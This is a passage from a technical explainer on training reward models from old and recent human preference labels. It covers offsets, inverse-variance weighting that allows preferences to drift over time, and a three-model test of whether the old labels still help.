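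Ratings and thumbs may also need an offset, such as the monthly leniency term for thumbs-up labels. If a new group of annotators rates every answer half a point lower, an offset of −0.5 accounts for the change. Comparisons and rating gaps don't need one, because an offset shared by both answers would cancel out.

### When people disagree about which answer is better

Scale, noise and offset terms cannot change the order of two answers, so they don't help when ratings and choices differ on which answer is better, as they did in 14% of Bansal and colleagues' pairs, or when people have changed their minds about a quality such as length. In these cases, a large old set can outweigh the recent one. In the earlier example, the longer answer won 60% of the old comparisons and 55% of the recent ones, and 59.5% when the two sets were pooled.

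Zhang and colleagues average the loss within each dataset before adding the two averages, so neither dataset dominates just because it is larger. In this example, the estimate would be 57.5%, still well above the current rate. Averaging this way also gives both datasets the same total weight, regardless of how much information each contains.

A better remedy is to let the old preference for length differ from the recent one by an unknown amount, and to state how large such a change typically is. If τ is its standard deviation, the old estimate has a variance of SE² + τ² as a guide to the present, where SE is its standard error. The developer then weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. With standard errors of 0.16 points for the old estimate and 0.5 for the recent one, this gives:

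| Typical change between periods (τ) | Weight on old labels | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 91% | 0.15 points |
| 0.2 points | 79% | 0.23 points |
| 0.5 points | 48% | 0.36 points |
| 1 point | 20% | 0.45 points |
| 5 points | 1% | 0.50 points |

If τ is 1 point, the old labels never get more than 20% of the weight, however many there are. Setting τ to 0 is the same as pooling the labels, and setting it very high amounts to training only on the recent ones. To choose a value, the developer can look at how much preferences changed between earlier periods, or have people judge a sample of old pairs again.

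In a reward model, the same method would add a correction to the scores for old labels, with a penalty that keeps the correction close to zero. The correction could depend on length, topic or tone. The more freely it can vary, the less the old labels contribute to current scores. A completely unrestricted correction would amount to training two separate models.

A developer can test the shared-reward assumption by training three models: one on recent labels only, one on all labels with a single reward, and one on all labels with a correction for the old ones. The test set should be recent detailed labels. If the single-reward model does worst and the corrected one does best, the old labels are useful but reflect somewhat different preferences. If the recent-only model does best, either the old labels conflict too much with the recent ones or the joint loss gives them too much weight, so the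 developer should try giving the old labels less weight before discarding them.

None of these joint-training studies ran such a test across time periods. Baur et al. and Metz et al. simulated all their feedback, and Viano et al. used ratings from GPT-4. Zhang et al. used human ratings from HelpSteer2 but did not separate labels by date.
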